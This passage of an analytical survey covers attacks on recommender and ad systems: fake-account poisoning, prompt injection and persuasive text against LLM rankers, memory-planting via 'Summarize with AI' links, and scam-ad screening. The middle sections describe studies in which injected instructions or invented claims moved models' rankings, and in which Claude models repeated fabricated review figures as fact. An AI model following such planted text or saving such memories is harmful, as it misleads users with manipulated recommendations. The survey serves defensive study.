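Fake accounts that work on a substitute model may do much less to the real one. An earlier attack called RevAdv raised the hit rate by 32% on the type of model it was designed for, but by only 16% to 22% on three others. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, try to close this gap. Their method repeatedly shifts the substitute's parameters a little in the direction that hurts the attack most, then adjusts the fake data to work against that version:

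minimize over fake data: maximum of attack loss(θ + Δ), for every change Δ no larger than ε

Here θ is the substitute model's parameters after training on the real and fake data, and the attack loss is low when the target ranks high. Fake data that still work after the worst small change to θ should also work on a different model. The paper's proof assumes that the real model's parameters are close to the substitute's. This is doubtful for models with different designs, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

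They used fake accounts equal to 1% of real users and five target items, and counted a hit if at least one target appeared in a person's top 20. The attacker had all the real behaviour data but didn't know the model. WRMF is the type of model that served as the substitute, and BPR and LightGCN are other designs:

| Dataset and model | Fake accounts | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with the new method |
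|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, WRMF | 60 | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| MovieLens, BPR | 60 | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| MovieLens, LightGCN | 60 | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| Gowalla (place check-ins), LightGCN | 131 | 0.99% | 1.65% | 2.13% |
| Amazon books, WRMF | 526 | 0.16% | 0.18% | 0.19% |

The paper reports gains on MovieLens of 48% for BPR and 27% for WRMF relative to no attack. Compared with RevAdv, the gains are 30% and 5%. As intended, the method helps most on models that differ from the substitute.

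On Amazon books, the strongest combination of attacks raised WRMF's hit rate only from 0.16% to 0.21%. If that holds for all 52,643 users, 526 fake accounts reached about 26 more people, or one for every 20 fake accounts. The catalogue has 91,599 books, compared with 3,232 films on MovieLens, so each target competes with far more items for a place in users' recommendations.

Xie and colleagues then tried three defences on MovieLens. PCA looks for fake users and removes them, APT adds fake users of its own during training to make the model more robust, and PamaCF trains the model to withstand disturbances that it adjusts for each user. For LightGCN, the hit rates in the top 10 were:

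| Attack | No defence | PCA | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevAdv | 1.86% | 1.84% | 1.70% | 1.67% |
| RevAdv with the new method | 2.59% | 2.41% | 2.53% | 2.16% |

Without an attack, the rate was about 1.5%. PamaCF therefore removed roughly 40% of the stronger attack's gain, assuming the defence doesn't change the normal rate. PCA removed less. The new method's fake users were harder to pick out because they were scattered among real users, whereas RevAdv's formed tight clusters.

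### Making accounts costly and limiting new ones

Platforms can ask for a phone number, limit sign-ups from one device, and cap how much an account does in an hour. If each verified account costs an attacker $1, creating fake accounts equal to 1% of a platform's million users costs $10,000. The IndirectAD attack uses 0.05%, which would cost $500, an amount many sellers could afford. Rate limits do little against these attacks because the fake accounts are no more active than ordinary customers. Phone and device checks also inconvenience honest people, including families who share a device and people without their own phone number.

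A less intrusive option is to let new accounts use the service normally but give their behaviour less weight in other people's recommendations. Suppose the shop counts each fake customer as a tenth of a customer because its account is new. The kettle's similarity to the lamp falls from 0.47 to 0.09, while its similarity to the teapot is 0.28, so Ana sees the teapot first again.

If a shop gives new accounts less weight, honest newcomers can still buy whatever they like, but their tastes have less influence on recommendations. This matters most when many of them belong to the same new group, such as speakers of a language the shop has just added. Attackers can also wait for their accounts to age or take over old ones, so trust should depend on more than age, for example on a history of paid orders, which is harder to fake than clicks.

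### Detecting coordinated accounts

SemanticShield first selects accounts that behave very much like another account or concentrate on unpopular items. A small language model then reads the titles and descriptions of everything each suspicious user chose, and judges whether the history makes sense for one person. The researchers tested it against six attacks. The table applies its average results on a news dataset to a site with 50,000 real users and 500 fake ones:

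| Detector | Fake accounts caught | Real users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 171 | 22,110 |
| CBS | 432 | 835 |
| SemanticShield | 497 | 120 |

PCA-VarSelect and CBS are older methods that use only behaviour data. PCA-VarSelect would flag 44% of all real users, which makes it unusable. SemanticShield is far better, but if the attacker needed only 25 accounts, as at IndirectAD's lowest share of fake accounts, it would still flag about 120 real people and at most 25 fake ones. Banning every flagged account would then mostly punish honest users, while leaving the flagged accounts' behaviour out of the training data would do those users little harm.

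SemanticShield was trained on examples of the same six attacks, but it also caught at least 96% of fake users from two attacks it hadn't seen. It has an advantage against fake accounts whose choices make no sense together, but language-model agents can now invent a person with consistent tastes and act as that person would. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), a detector's F1 score fell from about 0.9 on earlier attacks to about 0.35 on accounts run by such agents.

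Coordinated accounts may still be detectable if they act at the same time. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) therefore combines the text of reviews, the network of users and items, and the timing of each action. An attacker can spread the activity over several weeks, but this slows the attack and requires keeping the accounts running for longer.

Platforms can also monitor items instead of accounts. Mao and colleagues suggest looking for sudden increases in how often two items occur together, especially when one of them is obscure. But a film adaptation can cause the same pattern for a forgotten novel. If the platform holds back the new link between the items until someone has checked it, a false alarm delays a real trend by a day or so, and no reader loses an account.

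### Training that resists false data

Robust training is meant to limit the damage from fake users without identifying them. For example, *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) found that a robust method for filling in missing ratings held up considerably better than two alternatives when attackers tried to demote films.

Adversarial training deliberately alters the numbers a model uses to represent users and items, and trains the model to give good recommendations anyway. One such method, PamaCF, also improved ordinary recommendations. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) reports that the top 20 contained, on average, 13.8% more of the items people wanted than with the unprotected model. The method apparently does not harm honest users, but it stops only part of a strong attack, as the MovieLens results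 show.

Training for general robustness can even help attackers. Contrastive learning teaches a model to give similar results when parts of its data change, which makes recommendations more resistant to noise. In *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that it also made it easier for attackers to promote items on three datasets, while overall accuracy held up. The method spreads items more evenly through the learned space in which the model compares them with users. This brings obscure items closer to more users, whether a small seller or an attacker is promoting them.

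The effect may not be general. In Xie and colleagues' tests on MovieLens, RevAdv raised the hit rate by 18% for LightGCN without contrastive learning, and by 15% and 34% for two contrastive models. A platform considering contrastive learning should test promotion of single items separately from accuracy.

### Guarantees up to a fixed number of fake users

All of these defences can fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the fake users do. PORE trains many small recommenders, each on a random sample of users, and recommends the items that most of them choose. A sample without fake users can't be affected by them. With n real users, e fake ones and a sample of s, the chance of a clean sample is roughly

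(1 − s ÷ (n + e))^e

In the smaller MovieLens dataset, with 943 users and samples of 200, adding one fake user leaves 79% of the samples free of fake users. Adding five leaves about 30%, and adding ten leaves 9%. PORE uses each item's share of the votes to calculate how many of a person's ten recommendations must stay the same whatever the fake users do. With too many fake users, that number drops to zero.

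Honest users lose little accuracy with PORE. In tests without an attack, 33.3% of its top ten recommendations were items the user had chosen, compared with 33.1% for a single model of the same type. On a larger dataset, the figures were 26.3% and 27.0%. The main drawback is computation, since the standard set-up trains 100,000 small models. For a dataset with ten million ratings, the team reduced this to 1,000. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) derives a similar guarantee by randomly removing users and ratings from the training data.

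PORE's guarantee covers attempts to make recommendations worse in general, and Jia and colleagues leave promotion of a chosen item to future work. A guarantee that nine of ten recommendations will stay the same still leaves one place for the attacker's product, and on a page with a single ad slot, one place is all the attacker needs. The guarantee also holds only up to a certain number of fake users, so its practical value depends on how hard accounts are to get, and protection against five fake users is of little use on a site where anyone can register fifty in an afternoon.

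### From public datasets to live platforms

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms. They studied poisoning on its own, without bot detection, sign-up checks or analysis of account networks. They also had data from the same service as the recommender they attacked, and they expect the attack to transfer less well without such data.

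They also cite two older tests on live services. In 2013, researchers planted fake clicks on YouTube, Google and Amazon using cross-site request forgery, which makes a person's browser send requests without their knowledge. In 2017, another team attacked YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp with fake visits to pairs of items. These tests are good evidence that poisoning can work outside the laboratory, but the services have had years to change. The 2013 method used real people's browsers, so stricter checks on new accounts would not have stopped it.

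The share of fake users is a poor guide to the effort an attack needs on a large platform. In the kettle example, the number of fake customers needed depends on how many people buy the kettle, the teapot and the lamp, not on how many use the shop. An obscure item in a small niche could therefore be vulnerable on even the largest platform, although 0.05% of 400 million users is a seemingly prohibitive 200,000 accounts. With frequent retraining, a false link can take effect within minutes, but it may also fade once the fake activity stops.

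Poisoning an ad-delivery system costs money, and the public datasets leave out that cost. Suppose an advertiser bids $1 a click, its ad has a true click rate of 1%, and the runner-up's bid is worth $8 per thousand views. In a second-price auction, the advertiser pays 80 cents a click, or $8 for the ten clicks it gets per thousand views. If it adds five fake clicks per thousand views, the model learns a click rate of 1.5%. The price falls to 53 cents a click, but the advertiser now pays for 15 clicks, so the total is still $8. The fake clicks help it win auctions it would otherwise have lost, but they don't reduce the price it pays per view.

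This changes if the platform refunds the fake clicks but leaves them in the training data. The advertiser then pays about 53 cents for each of ten real clicks, or $5.33 in total, so poisoning the model gets it a discount of a third.

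## Protecting language-model recommenders from manipulated text

Manipulating a recommender with fake accounts takes time and money. If the recommender uses a language model to read product descriptions or web pages, a seller may get the same result by editing its own page. Shopping assistants and chatbots with web search, for example, fetch text about several products, pass it to a language model, and show the user the ranking that the model writes.

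Language-model recommenders are vulnerable to manipulated text because they receive the platform's instructions, such as "rank these kettles by how well they fit the request", and the sellers' descriptions as one sequence of text. Training teaches the model to follow some parts and treat the rest as information, but nothing in the software enforces the difference. A conventional click model can't follow instructions in a listing, although sellers can still manipulate it with popular keywords.

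### Instructions, claims and planted memories

A seller who wants a language-model recommender to rank its kettle first can use prompt injection, which means adding an instruction telling the model to do so, perhaps where shoppers won't see it. The seller can also write persuasive copy, such as a claim that experts rate the kettle best. This copy contains no instructions and looks like ordinary advertising, but it may still move the kettle up, whether or not the claim is true.

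The seller can also try to plant an entry in an assistant's memory, the notes that many assistants keep about a user between conversations. An entry that names the seller as a trusted source could affect recommendations weeks later, even if the assistant doesn't read the seller's page that day.

A filter that looks for instructions will miss persuasive claims. Checking current web pages also will not detect manipulated text that the assistant saved to its memory earlier.

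### Which rankers follow injected instructions

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that choose the better of two documents, choose the best of four, or rank four. The researchers added text to a document the model had not preferred, either telling the model to choose it or redefining relevance so that it would qualify. They ran up to 4,096 trials for each combination.

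Given two documents, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B switched to the altered one in 99% to 100% of trials on the main dataset. Larger models were generally more vulnerable. For example, a direct order worked in 16% of trials on the smallest Gemma-3 model and 99% on the largest. However, the attacks succeeded in only about 3% of valid trials on Flan-T5, an older type of model that processes the whole input in a separate encoder before it writes an answer.

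The team then had the models rank 100 search results per query, with injected text in every irrelevant one. They scored the rankings with nDCG@10, which is 1 when the best documents fill the top ten in the right order. In the worst case, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.73 to 0.07, far below the 0.51 of a plain keyword search. The larger Flan-T5 model stayed between 0.69 and 0.71. Without an attack, it scored about 7% less than the best model in the test, which may be an acceptable tradeoff for resisting these two attacks. But Flan-T5 failed to give valid answers when it had to order a whole list. The smallest Gemma-3 model also held steady, but only at 0.23, which is too low to be useful even without an attack.

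The drop to 0.07 applies to a market in which sellers manipulate the listing of every irrelevant product. A single seller controls only its own listing and would do much less damage. However, the attacks worked best on the dataset with the shortest documents, which averaged 50 words. Many ads are shorter than that, so an injected instruction would make up more of the text.

### How much persuasive copy can gain

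Marketers call the practice of editing text to rise in a language model's answers generative engine optimization, or GEO. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 methods on 729 items, mostly products, in lists of seven to ten. They measured

rank gain = (old rank − new rank) ÷ (number of items − 1)

so moving from last to first scores 1. They also tried two filters, a list of promotional words and a language model that judges whether a text aims to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. These are results for the main ranker, Llama-3.1-8B:

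| Method | Average rank gain | Items moved to first place | Edits the judge flagged | Gain left after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error against the ranker, text by Llama | 0.179 | 24% | 60% | 0.054 |
| Trial and error against the ranker, text by Qwen | 0.177 | 22% | 22% | 0.081 |
| Rewriting in several persuasive styles | 0.125 | 22% | 31% | 0.015 |
| Rewriting in an authoritative style | 0.083 | 9% | 10% | 0.043 |
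| RAF, text optimized on the ranker's parameters | 0.026 | 6% | 55% | about 0 |

A gain of 0.179 is about 1.6 places in a list of ten. Most of the rewriting methods beat RAF, even though they used a model with no access to the ranker and RAF's designers assume full access to it. RAF had looked strong in its own tests, where *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported average ranks of 2.4 to 5.3, compared with 5.5 by chance. GEO-Bench tested RAF's text with a ranking prompt that the text was not optimized for.

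The test set-up can affect the measured gain more than the attack does. Nimase and colleagues scored texts from StealthRank, another method that uses the ranker's parameters, with two evaluation scripts. The average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's own script and 0.05 with the shared one. Results also depend on the ranker. Rewriting in several styles produced a gain of 0.279 on Mistral-7B but only 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini.

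Keeping the prompt secret is not a complete defence, because an attacker can try to reconstruct it. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) queried a recommender built on a small Llama model, inferred a similar prompt, and trained a substitute model on 20% of the real behaviour data. They then rewrote the titles of five unpopular items to resemble titles that the substitute often recommended, and added fake user histories equal in number to 2% of the real users.

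For Amazon beauty products, the attack nearly quadrupled the share of users who saw a target in their top ten, from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. If those rates hold for all 40,226 users, that is 12 more people for about 800 fake accounts. On Goodreads, a book site, no target reached anyone's top ten, and in the top fifty the attack did no better than a much simpler one that inserts punctuation into titles.

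### Recommenders that read the web

In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for recommendations such as the top five restaurants in a city. They saved the pages each model found, edited one, and gave the whole set back to the model. Sonnet 5 wrote the edits in the tests of both models, with up to 20 attempts per trial to get a chosen business ranked first.

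The edits succeeded in 62 of 124 trials. With the original pages, the same businesses never came first in 160 runs. The team repeated the 62 successful edits in fresh sessions, where Haiku put the business first 94% of the time and Sonnet 58%. The overall success rate of 50% is slightly inflated because a quarter of the trials used only techniques that had worked before. The rate was 43% in the trials that covered all 23 techniques.

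Plain claims worked much better than orders. In the visible text of a page, claims succeeded in 10 of 12 trials and orders in 2 of 12. Sonnet sometimes recognized an order as an embedded instruction and named the page it came from.

In one trial, the edits promoted a tour operator through link titles and image descriptions, which most visitors never read. General praise earned the operator only an honourable mention. It rose to second place when the edits included an invented review-site ranking and an exact number of reviews, the kind of evidence Sonnet had cited for the operator's rivals. Sonnet still wrote that the operator "markets itself as" top-rated. Two attempts later, Sonnet ranked the operator first and stated the invented figures as fact.

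These results all come from four requests and two models, and the edits were allowed to include false claims. The models also received the edited page every time, whereas a live recommender would have to find it first.

### Whether the text survives the pipeline

Editing a page can change whether a search finds it. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks on Amazon listings in a three-stage system. A search component picks ten listings, and a language model, Qwen3-8B, reorders them and keeps five. The same model then recommends three products to the user.

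In the main test, the team altered the listing that normally came tenth, which the second stage would have cut. They ran each attack once with the listing guaranteed a place among the ten, and once with the search repeated on the edited text. The table averages the results for two search methods, with 200 queries each:

| Attack | Found by the search | Among the five | Recommended | Recommended with a guaranteed place |
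|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order to the model | 59% | 21% | 15% | 44% |
| Model-written text, review style | 92% | 61% | 47% | 55% |
| Model-written text, reasoning style | 95% | 68% | 54% | 50% |
| Trial and error | 88% | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| Text optimized on the model's parameters (three methods) | 75% | 4% | 1% | 2% |

An attack has to pass every stage, so the rates multiply:

overall success = share found × share of those kept × share of those recommended

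For the fixed order, this is 59% × 35% × 72%, or about 15%. The order was the strongest attack on the reordering model, but it added words unrelated to the shopper's request, so the search often dropped the listing. The reasoning-style text repeated the request several times, so the search ranked the listing higher, and the attack did slightly better in the full system than when the listing was guaranteed a place.

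Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated the danger. Their figures support this for the fixed order, whose success fell by two thirds, and to a lesser extent for trial and error, but not for the reasoning-style text. The methods that optimize text on the model's parameters hardly worked even with a guaranteed place, although the paper describes them as collapsing in the pipeline.

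A company that tested only its ranking model would focus on blocking crude instructions, many of which its search already removes, and underestimate the threat from fluent text that matches what people search for. The safer test is to edit a listing, rebuild the search index, and send real requests through the whole system.

The study probably overstates the danger too. Every altered listing already ranked sixth or tenth for the request, so the results are weak evidence about obscure products that the search would never have found. The team chose Qwen3-8B partly because it is easy to manipulate. The system also used only titles and descriptions, whereas a real shop can use ratings and sales as well. In an ad auction, the seller's bid and the predicted click rate would also affect the result. But the success rate was about 50%, so it could be much lower in practice without being negligible.

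### Promotional memories

In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that ordinary companies were trying to plant memories in AI assistants. The companies' websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Free software for making such buttons was available online.

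The researchers found at least 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. They searched links in email traffic over 60 days, so they would have missed buttons that appeared only on websites. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

These figures cover only attempts, so they are good evidence that companies want this kind of influence but weak evidence that they have it. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or whether any later recommendation changed. It noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported cases in its own assistant, Copilot.

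### Separating data from instructions

Microsoft (2025) combines two kinds of defence against instructions hidden in content. Probabilistic defences make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones rule out a particular result whatever the text contains.

Separating data from instructions is usually probabilistic. The software marks sellers' text as outside content, and training teaches the model not to take orders from it. In SIREN, Caville and colleagues passed their edited pages to Claude through a channel meant for search results, not user instructions. Orders in visible text rarely worked, but claims usually did. The team didn't run the same attacks without the separate channel, so the channel's effect is unknown, but marking a false claim as data doesn't make it less convincing.

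A stricter design first extracts facts such as capacity, material and price into fixed fields, then ranks products only on those fields. This keeps instructions to the model out of the ranking step, because there is no field for them. False values, such as an inflated capacity, can still get through, and the ranking ignores any useful detail that has no field.

Separation also helps less against promotional memories, because the prefilled request arrives as if the user had typed it. The assistant therefore has to treat text from a link as outside content too.

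### Screening the text

Ready-made filters miss the attacks that matter most. Yin and colleagues tested three on the listings from their pipeline study. Only Prompt Guard was good at finding the fixed order, and it found almost none of the review-style and reasoning-style texts. The other two missed most of the fixed orders as well.

The team then trained Prompt Guard on examples of all seven attacks. With equal numbers of altered and clean listings, its average F1 score rose to 96.9%. With one altered listing for every nine clean ones, F1 fell to 81.2%, and about 29% of its alarms were false. The test used new queries but the same attacks, so it doesn't show how the filter would handle a new attack.

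GEO-Bench's judge had no such training and did worse. Suppose a shop has a million listings, and 1% of them contain Qwen's trial-and-error text. At the benchmark's setting, the judge would correctly flag 2,200 of the altered listings (22%) and wrongly flag 59,400 of the others (6%). The shop can't delete all 61,600 listings on that evidence, but it could rank them on trusted data alone until someone has checked them, which would harm honest sellers much less than deletion.

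### Limiting what text can do

The platform can also cap the effect of text on the ranking. In the earlier example, two yarn shops each bid $1 a click, and their ads were worth $153 and $104 per thousand views. Suppose a language model that reads the ads may change each value by at most 10%. The second shop's ad can't rise above about $114 however well the shop manipulates its text, so it still loses to the first.

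The cap doesn't remove all the harm. In a second-price auction, the winner's price rises from 68 to 75 cents a click because the runner-up now appears more valuable. A 10% change is also enough to change the winner when two ads have nearly equal value. A tighter cap reduces both problems but makes the language model less useful, especially for new products with no sales history. None of the 2026 studies described here tests such a cap, so a platform would have to find the right level by experiment.

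Some claims can be checked directly. If a page calls a kettle the cheapest, the shop can check the claim against its price data. In SIREN's tour example, a lookup on the review site would have exposed the invented figures. Caville and colleagues suggest giving less weight to a claim that independent sources don't support, but they haven't tested this. The sources must really be independent, because one company can publish the same claim on ten websites.

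Shoppers' behaviour gives slower but broader evidence of manipulation. Suppose the top-ranked kettle normally sells to 2% of the people who view it. If a kettle reaches first place because of its text, then gets only 20 purchases from 2,000 views instead of the expected 40, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the system should lower its rank. This check catches misleading text even when no filter recognizes it, unless the seller also buys fake activity.

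Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't remember creating. Few people are likely to do this regularly. The assistant would be safer if it asked before saving anything that came from a link and stored the source and date with each entry. It could then remove every entry from the same source after an attack. When a saved entry affects a recommendation, the assistant could also show that entry next to the answer.

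### Where honest marketing ends

Search engines already forbid the clearest cases of text manipulation. In 2024 Microsoft's Bing banned text that attempts prompt injection and threatened to demote or delist offending sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024). Search Engine Journal reports that Bing later expanded this into a section on AI manipulation. Bing's rule on keyword stuffing now also covers "artificially engineered language", meaning text designed to trigger citations or AI responses.

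That second rule is hard to apply. A seller who adds a kettle's correct capacity because assistants use it is engineering the text for a machine, but shoppers benefit too. Inventing a review score is dishonest whether a person or a model reads it. A hidden instruction to the model is also easy to judge, since it is of no use to shoppers.

The difficult case is copy that is visible and contains no false facts, but is written in a tone that leads language models to rank it higher. In GEO-Bench, rewriting descriptions in an authoritative style moved 9% of items to first place. Punishing sellers for this would be unfair, because advertisers have always written confidently. It makes more sense to treat the effect as a fault in the ranker and reduce it through training or a cap. Otherwise every seller has to hire someone to write for the model. Caville and colleagues cite evidence that one seller's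 gain may not last once several competitors do the same, in which case they all pay for the rewriting and shoppers don't benefit.

### Safeguards in ChatGPT's ads

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, appear apart from its answers, and don't influence those answers. By default, the model can't see the ads. This is a strong safeguard if it works as described, because instructions that an advertiser puts in an ad can't affect a model that never receives the ad.

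The chat model still receives an ad if a user chooses "Ask ChatGPT" on it. OpenAI states that advertisers don't influence the response, but it doesn't explain how it prevents them from doing so. The system that selects ads also uses the advertiser's title, copy, landing page and "context hints", so manipulated text could affect which ad appears. Keeping ads away from the model doesn't protect it from manipulated text on ordinary web pages, which a company can edit without buying an ad.

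OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) describe automated checks of ads and landing pages before the ads run, human review of some cases, and monitoring afterwards. Advertisers may not hide forbidden content from reviewers or undermine the security of the ad system. These rules would plausibly cover prompt injection, but they do not mention it. The reviewing software includes language models, so an advertiser could also write injected instructions for the reviewer.

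Outsiders can't easily check whether the separation holds. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objects in *OpenAI’s New Business Model* that users cannot audit whether answers subtly favour a product. OpenAI could let an independent tester place harmless marked text in ads and landing pages, then check whether it affects either the answers or the choice of ads.

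## Screening out fraudulent advertisers

An ad can deceive its readers even if it can't manipulate a language model. Scam advertisers usually don't need to attack the delivery system. They bid, pay and report conversions as any shop would, and the system shows their ads to people likely to respond.

### How a working system helps a scam

Suppose a fake investment firm can pay $500 for each victim, and one viewer in 10,000 falls for its ad. The firm can then bid up to $50 per thousand views. An honest shop that can pay $20 per order and gets one order per thousand views can bid only $20, so the scam wins the auction. The firm's website then reports each victim as a conversion, and the model learns what the victims have in common. If the model finds a group in which one viewer in 2,000 responds, the scam's bid for that group rises to $250. The model's predicted response rates may all be accurate,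 so a calibration check would not flag the ad.

According to internal Meta documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the company's personalization shows people ads that match their interests. Reuters reported on the documents in several articles in late 2025, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces. KTVU's *Santa Clara County sues Meta, alleging tech giant profited from scam ads* reports that the California county accuses Meta of doing this deliberately. But a model that learns from scam ads in the same way as from other ads would show these people more scams even if nobody intended it. A platform can delete the clicks on a scam ad from its training data and from people's histories, but only once it has identified the ad as a scam.

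In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested Meta's checks with ads that offered a return of 10% a week, or more than 14,000% a year. He ran them through accounts that resellers had obtained from large Chinese ad agencies, for a sign-up fee of $30 or less. The ads started going live within 20 minutes, reached more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen inquiries. Meta's AI tool also offered ten other versions, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" This was a single small test, and the accounts had special protection from automatic removal. In an earlier trial without that protection, Meta's systems shut down flagged ads immediately.

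### The stages of defence

A platform can stop a scam at several points:

| Stage | What the platform examines | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Who is paying for the ads | Scammers use stolen or rented accounts and forged documents |
| Review before approval | The ad and the page it leads to | The page looks different to reviewers |
| Rechecks | Changes since approval | The scam makes its money before the next check |
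| User reports | Complaints from people who saw the ad | Reports come late, and the platform may ignore them |
| Suspension | The advertiser's whole record | The scammer opens a new account |

Google began verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and reported in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. Most advertisers on Meta in 2025 needed only a user account with a name and a birth date. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of Meta's ad revenue in 2024 and 70% in 2025, according to The Media Leader. Meta (2026) aims to raise that share to 90% by the end of 2026, with the rest coming from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. The verified share of advertisers can be much lower than the verified share of revenue, because a few large companies spend so much. In November 2026 Meta's policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan said 50% of advertisers were verified, according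 to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026).

The best evidence on advertiser verification comes from Taiwan and Singapore, which require it by law. In Meta's own tests, it immediately reduced scam ads there by up to 29%. Taiwan's government reports much larger falls, of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation, but its figures cover only those two kinds of scam. The government also scans ads with its own AI system, runs a reporting portal and fines platforms, so verification alone doesn't explain the falls. When Meta blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, its system showed their ads more often in other countries and, according to one document, the harm moved with them.

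### Cloaking and late checks

Ad review covers the page an ad links to, because the ad itself may contain nothing false. Scammers respond with cloaking, which means showing reviewers a different page from the one users see. A suspected reviewer might see a blog about saving money, while everyone else sees the fake investment offer. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese ad business, reported that Chinese firms sell tools for disguising fraudulent ads as harmless ones.

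To detect cloaking, the platform has to visit the page as an ordinary customer would, from various places and devices, and compare the results. To get past a similar disguise, Wu and colleagues made their simulated phones look as if someone had been using them. A difference between two visits isn't proof of fraud, since honest shops also change prices and languages by country. A page that sells saucepans to one visitor and cryptocurrency to another is much stronger evidence.

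The platform also needs to repeat the check after approval, because a scammer can swap an honest page for a fraudulent one the next day. The harm from a late check depends on whether the ad keeps running until then. Meta let flagged ads from its 11 largest Chinese agencies keep running until a person had reviewed them. The review could take days or never happen, and according to one internal document, the delay gave scammers enough time to achieve their aims. If an ad gets 100,000 views an hour, a two-day wait adds 4.8 million views. Pausing the ad instead would cost an honest advertiser two days of sales.

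Even a perfect review catches only the ads that break the platform's own rules. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its policies. Those that didn't included promotions for fake concert tickets and job ads from companies posing as large technology firms.

User reports can reveal scams that the reviewers never saw, but only if somebody acts on them. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that people filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. (These reports concerned messages, so the figure for ads may differ.)

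Meta was also slow to suspend fraudulent advertisers. According to a 2024 document, it blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for financial fraud, and some large spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. A suspended scammer can also return under another name unless the platform links the new account to the old one, for example by its payment details.

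### What Google's 99% measures

According to Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, the company blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025, over 99% of them before anyone saw them. It also suspended more than 24.9 million advertiser accounts. About 602 million of the ads, or 7%, broke the rules most closely associated with scams, and 4 million of the suspended accounts were involved in scam-related activity.

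The 99% is a share of the ads Google caught:

reported share = ads stopped before anyone saw them ÷ all ads caught

To know how well the system protects people, one would need

true share = ads stopped before anyone saw them ÷ (ads caught + ads missed)

If Google missed 100 million bad ads, the true share of bad ads blocked before they ran would be about 98%. If it missed 8.3 billion, the true share would be just under 50%. The reported figure would be 99% in both cases, because it counts only the ads Google caught. Elsewhere in the report, Google writes that it blocked over 99% of "policy-violating ads" before they ran, without mentioning this limit. Estimating the number of missed ads requires checking a random sample of the ads that got through.

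Counting ads instead of views also hides how many people a scam reaches. A scammer may submit the same ad a thousand times and get one copy approved. Google would then have stopped 99.9% of the copies, but the one that ran could still reach a million people.

Google also reports that it reduced wrongful suspensions by 80% in 2025, which it attributes to its Gemini models' better understanding of what an ad is meant to do. Making fewer such mistakes allows a platform to act on weaker evidence. But without the number of wrongful suspensions or of scammers left active, we cannot tell whether Google's overall judgement improved or it simply became more lenient.

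### Meta's internal documents

Meta's documents are unusual because they include estimates of the scam ads that got past its screening. In a December 2024 document, Meta estimated that people saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. In another, it estimated that such ads brought in about $7 billion a year. These estimates imply that advertisers paid roughly $1.28 per thousand views, so scammers can reach many possible victims cheaply.

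Meta had also projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view. He called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive," saying it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to provide a corrected figure. A Meta representative later suggested that "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of 2024 revenue, according to The Media Leader. That is about $5 billion to $7 billion, close to the documents' estimate for higher-risk ads.

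Meta banned advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud. It charged suspected scammers higher prices if the software was less certain. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers couldn't take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million, including revenue from honest ads blocked by mistake. Over six months, Meta earned about $3.5 billion from the scam ads that posed the greatest legal risk, so even a team that made no mistakes could have removed only about 4% of that revenue. Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager in charge had written to staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

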